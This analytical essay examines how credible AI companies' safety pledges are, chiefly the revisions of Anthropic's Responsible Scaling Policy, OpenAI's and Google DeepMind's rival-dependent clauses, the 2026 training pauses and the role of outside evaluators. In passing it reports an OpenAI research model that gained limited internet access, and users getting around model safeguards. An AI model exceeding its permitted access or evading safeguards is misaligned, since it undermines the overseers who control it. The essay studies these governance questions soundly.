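Governments have recently taken positions that are much easier to abandon than chips held abroad. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China would lose little by shortening the draft list, and might even get a concession in return. The controls restrict what others may obtain but do not commit China to slower development, so dropping them would not break a promise of restraint.

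In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that withdrew would face some embarrassment, and France, as the host, would probably face the most. But a signatory could do less testing without withdrawing, and say that testing had not been appropriate.

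Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres has no AI programme to hold back, so his call is neither a threat nor an assurance. If countries miss the deadline, the UN may lose some authority, but governments that never agreed to it will not have broken a promise.

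## What became of AI companies' safety pledges

AI companies have promised restraint in more detail than governments have. Since 2023, several have published if-then commitments, which are pledges to apply stated safeguards, or to pause, if their AI reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has revised it eight times since. These revisions are the longest record from any company of what happens to a pledge as the time to keep it approaches.

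### How Anthropic's pledge changed

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

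The table lists the revisions most relevant to that promise, taken mainly from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

| Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three; a threshold for AI that can copy itself became a prompt for more tests |
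| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds; no more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals did |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
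| July 2026 | 3.4 | The same threshold no longer covers AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |

The early changes were small, and some followed lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which are still listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and doubled the interval between tests. The insider exemption came in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at that level came mostly from users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from stolen models.

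The pledge also changed how Anthropic acted. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 to work on this one, believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without a very similar policy. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

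Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic separated the safeguards it planned to adopt by itself from stricter ones it recommended to the whole industry. Of the stricter ones, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do the safety research they wanted to do.

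Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. Its test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible".

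That last point is hard to dispute, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause, which it had made precisely for the case in which safeguards were not ready. The justification therefore depends on the argument about careless rivals, which holds only if the rivals become more dangerous when a careful company leaves, or if the careful company makes them safer by staying. If each extra racer adds a lot of danger, as it must for the race to be a game of Chicken, stopping alone still makes a disaster less likely.

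### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Its models cross that threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

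| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
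| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. The second commitment would suit a player in a Stag Hunt, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive competitor can prevent it from applying. With four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, Anthropic would have enough evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

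The policy soon came close to a test. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors it had met the automated research threshold. The company said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. It told investors it was still working out the implications.

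The first two commitments probably did not require a delay. Amodei wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a lasting lead unlikely. There is also little sign that every competitor could make a strong safety argument. The 2025 version also had a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and Karnofsky says people generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. If Anthropic had kept that version, it would probably have had to choose in November among meeting that standard, pausing, and rewriting the pledge just as it began to apply.

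### Whether the old pledge was binding

Karnofsky argues that the pledges were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies, had suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. A company using it would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

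Critics remember stronger assurances. One says that Anthropic employees explained more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. The critics argue that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it no longer wants to pause. Karnofsky accepts that the complaint about broken promises probably has some truth to it, but he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

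Both accounts can be accurate. The people who designed the pledge may have wanted regulation all along while their colleagues presented the pledge as a guarantee. "Public commitment" is a strong phrase for a document that its author expects to revise, and few outsiders would have read a footnote as a warning that the promise to pause might be dropped. But Anthropic was open about its power to revise the policy, and anyone who relied on the pledge was assuming that embarrassment would keep the company from using that power.

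How much outsiders can learn from a pledge that a company can rewrite depends on how much the company would lose by rewriting it. Suppose a company gains 3 units of goodwill and recruits by promising to pause at some threshold, which it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of ever reaching. At that threshold, a careful company would lose 20 by pausing and an ambitious one would lose 50. If either would lose only 10 by rewriting the pledge, both make the promise, both would rewrite it rather than pause, and each expects a net gain of 2. If either would lose 40 by rewriting, the ambitious company would still rewrite rather than pause, so it expects a net loss of 1 and makes no promise. The careful company makes the promise because it would keep its word and still expects a net gain of 1. In this example, outsiders can tell the two apart only if a company would lose more than 30 by rewriting.

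A company can also rewrite its pledge before it reaches the threshold, when doing so looks less like a breach. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within about two years. He sees no plausible way the company could have met the matching standards by then without a pause, perhaps of years, or a comparable slowdown. Two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for AI research, but added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

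Karnofsky also thinks that the strict pledge distorted the company's judgement of risk. If finding a model dangerous would stop the business, everyone involved has a reason to judge it safe. Anthropic's declaration in November supports this a little. The company said, based on forecasts, that its most serious threshold had been met, when this no longer triggered an automatic pause. A critic could reply that the admission was easy because it had so few consequences.

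Anthropic's lobbying gives mixed evidence on whether regulation was its aim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. But a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices, and that leaked in October, did not include everything the company wanted. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that some ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were too new to have been put into legal language. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered the draft's terms as a starting point.

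### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) stated more broadly that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

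OpenAI and Anthropic both make their restraint depend on rivals, but with opposite defaults. OpenAI's 2025 clause keeps its requirements in place unless the company can show that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic's current appendix leaves it free to proceed unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are behaving well. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause is stricter. But one reckless release could give every company with such a clause a reason to loosen its rules.

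Researchers who scored companies on their promises found large gaps. Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), checked 16 companies against eight promises made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the written policies of 12 companies at between 8 and 35 percent. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

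### Pauses in 2026

As of July 2026, no careful developer had stopped while others carried on, according to Anthropic's policy. Within five months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced pauses of some kind.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the rules it has adopted since. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also requires written safety cases (arguments backed by evidence) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

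Anthropic's pause was longer and had no such trigger. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said no security incident had prompted the delay.

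A pause is weaker evidence of restraint when it follows an accident, because even a company that cared only about profit might stop for 11 days to fix a dangerous leak and limit its legal liability. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way, although the company also stood to gain from better security and from looking responsible just after its stock market debut. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, as a way of protecting Anthropic's market position.

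Anthropic's newest pledge is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the pledge to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more welcoming but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, so it has promised little that it could later be accused of breaking.

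Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot observe what the company believes. The 2023 pledge at least tied a pause to tests and safeguards that they could ask about.

### Which explanation fits

Competitive pressure clearly played a part in version 3.0, since Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason. In Chicken, a driver who swerves loses credibility by giving up a threat out of fear of the crash. Anthropic instead gave up a promise to hold back, because it feared the consequences of holding back alone. A rival would be wrong to conclude from this that Anthropic yields under pressure, because version 3.0 made Anthropic more likely to keep racing.

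Noisy monitoring describes the policy's daily operation well. In August Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In the theorem about impermanent reputations, observers see only noisy evidence of what the player did but the player itself knows, whereas Anthropic was unaware of the gap.

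It was just as hard to tell whether Anthropic had reached the threshold for automated research, which was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. If experts with inside access can't settle whether a company has reached its stopping point, outsiders have little chance of detecting that it has passed it.

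However, noise can't explain the most important change, because Anthropic announced that it would no longer promise to pause alone. Observers didn't have to infer this from a long series of lapses.

The pledge is best explained as a commitment that nobody enforced. It demanded little of Anthropic while dangerous capabilities seemed far away, and the company dropped it before it could require a long pause. No visible penalty followed. Nine months later Anthropic had a record-breaking stock market debut, and although its shares briefly fell below the offer price, there is no sign that the dropped pledge was the reason. Investors may prefer a company that is free to continue development without pausing. As with a leader who backs down unpunished, rivals have reason to consider the company's next promise less binding.

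It is unknown whether anyone came to believe later pledges less. No published survey compares what rivals, employees or regulators expected of Anthropic before and after February 2026. Online critics were angry, but many had doubted the pledge from the start. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but did not say whether they expected Anthropic to slow down.

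Hiring data might help show whether weakening the pledge made Anthropic's commitments less credible. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. If he is right, dropping a valued practice should make hiring harder, and the company's records of accepted and rejected offers would show whether it did. Rivals' internal discussions of version 3.0 would be better evidence. Without either source, a researcher can show only that the pledge itself weakened.

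### What could make a pledge costlier to break

Outside evaluators raise the chance that somebody notices a hidden breach. Suppose a company gains 10 by quietly skipping a safeguard and loses 40 if it is caught. It comes out ahead on average by skipping the safeguard as long as the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

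METR's reviews have had some effect. In its November review, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI progress had sped up. After its earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from telling the public about some forecasts, including those for future models, and Anthropic based its November decision on that kind of forecast. Evaluators also can't do much when a company openly revises a promise. They could have reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its promise, but that was already public.

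Published risk reports make it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical at first but came to think the company was revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself. A company that admits to an eleven-month gap looks worse than one that never checked, so if observers punish every admission, companies will make fewer of them.

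Anthropic also publishes nonbinding goals and has met some of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. Meeting that goal took work but did not require delaying a product, so it is weak evidence that the company would keep a promise to pause.

Legal liability may have prompted Anthropic to disclose more than its safety policy did. In October, Anthropic warned in the first version of its stock market filing that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and eight days after that it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which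 gives them a reason to update a filing that they don't have for a voluntary pledge. The sequence fits that explanation, though the evidence may also have changed in those two weeks.

Safety laws have so far constrained developers less than the penalties suggest. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and the EU can fine one up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover. But developers largely write their own frameworks, and California lets them make changes if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic also addresses these laws partly in a separate compliance document, so it can revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what regulators enforce.

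A law would bind companies more tightly if it set the condition for holding back and they could not amend it. Amodei's proposed speed limit could work that way. If Congress set the waiting period, a company could no longer recommend a wait of at least 60 days while setting its own at 14.
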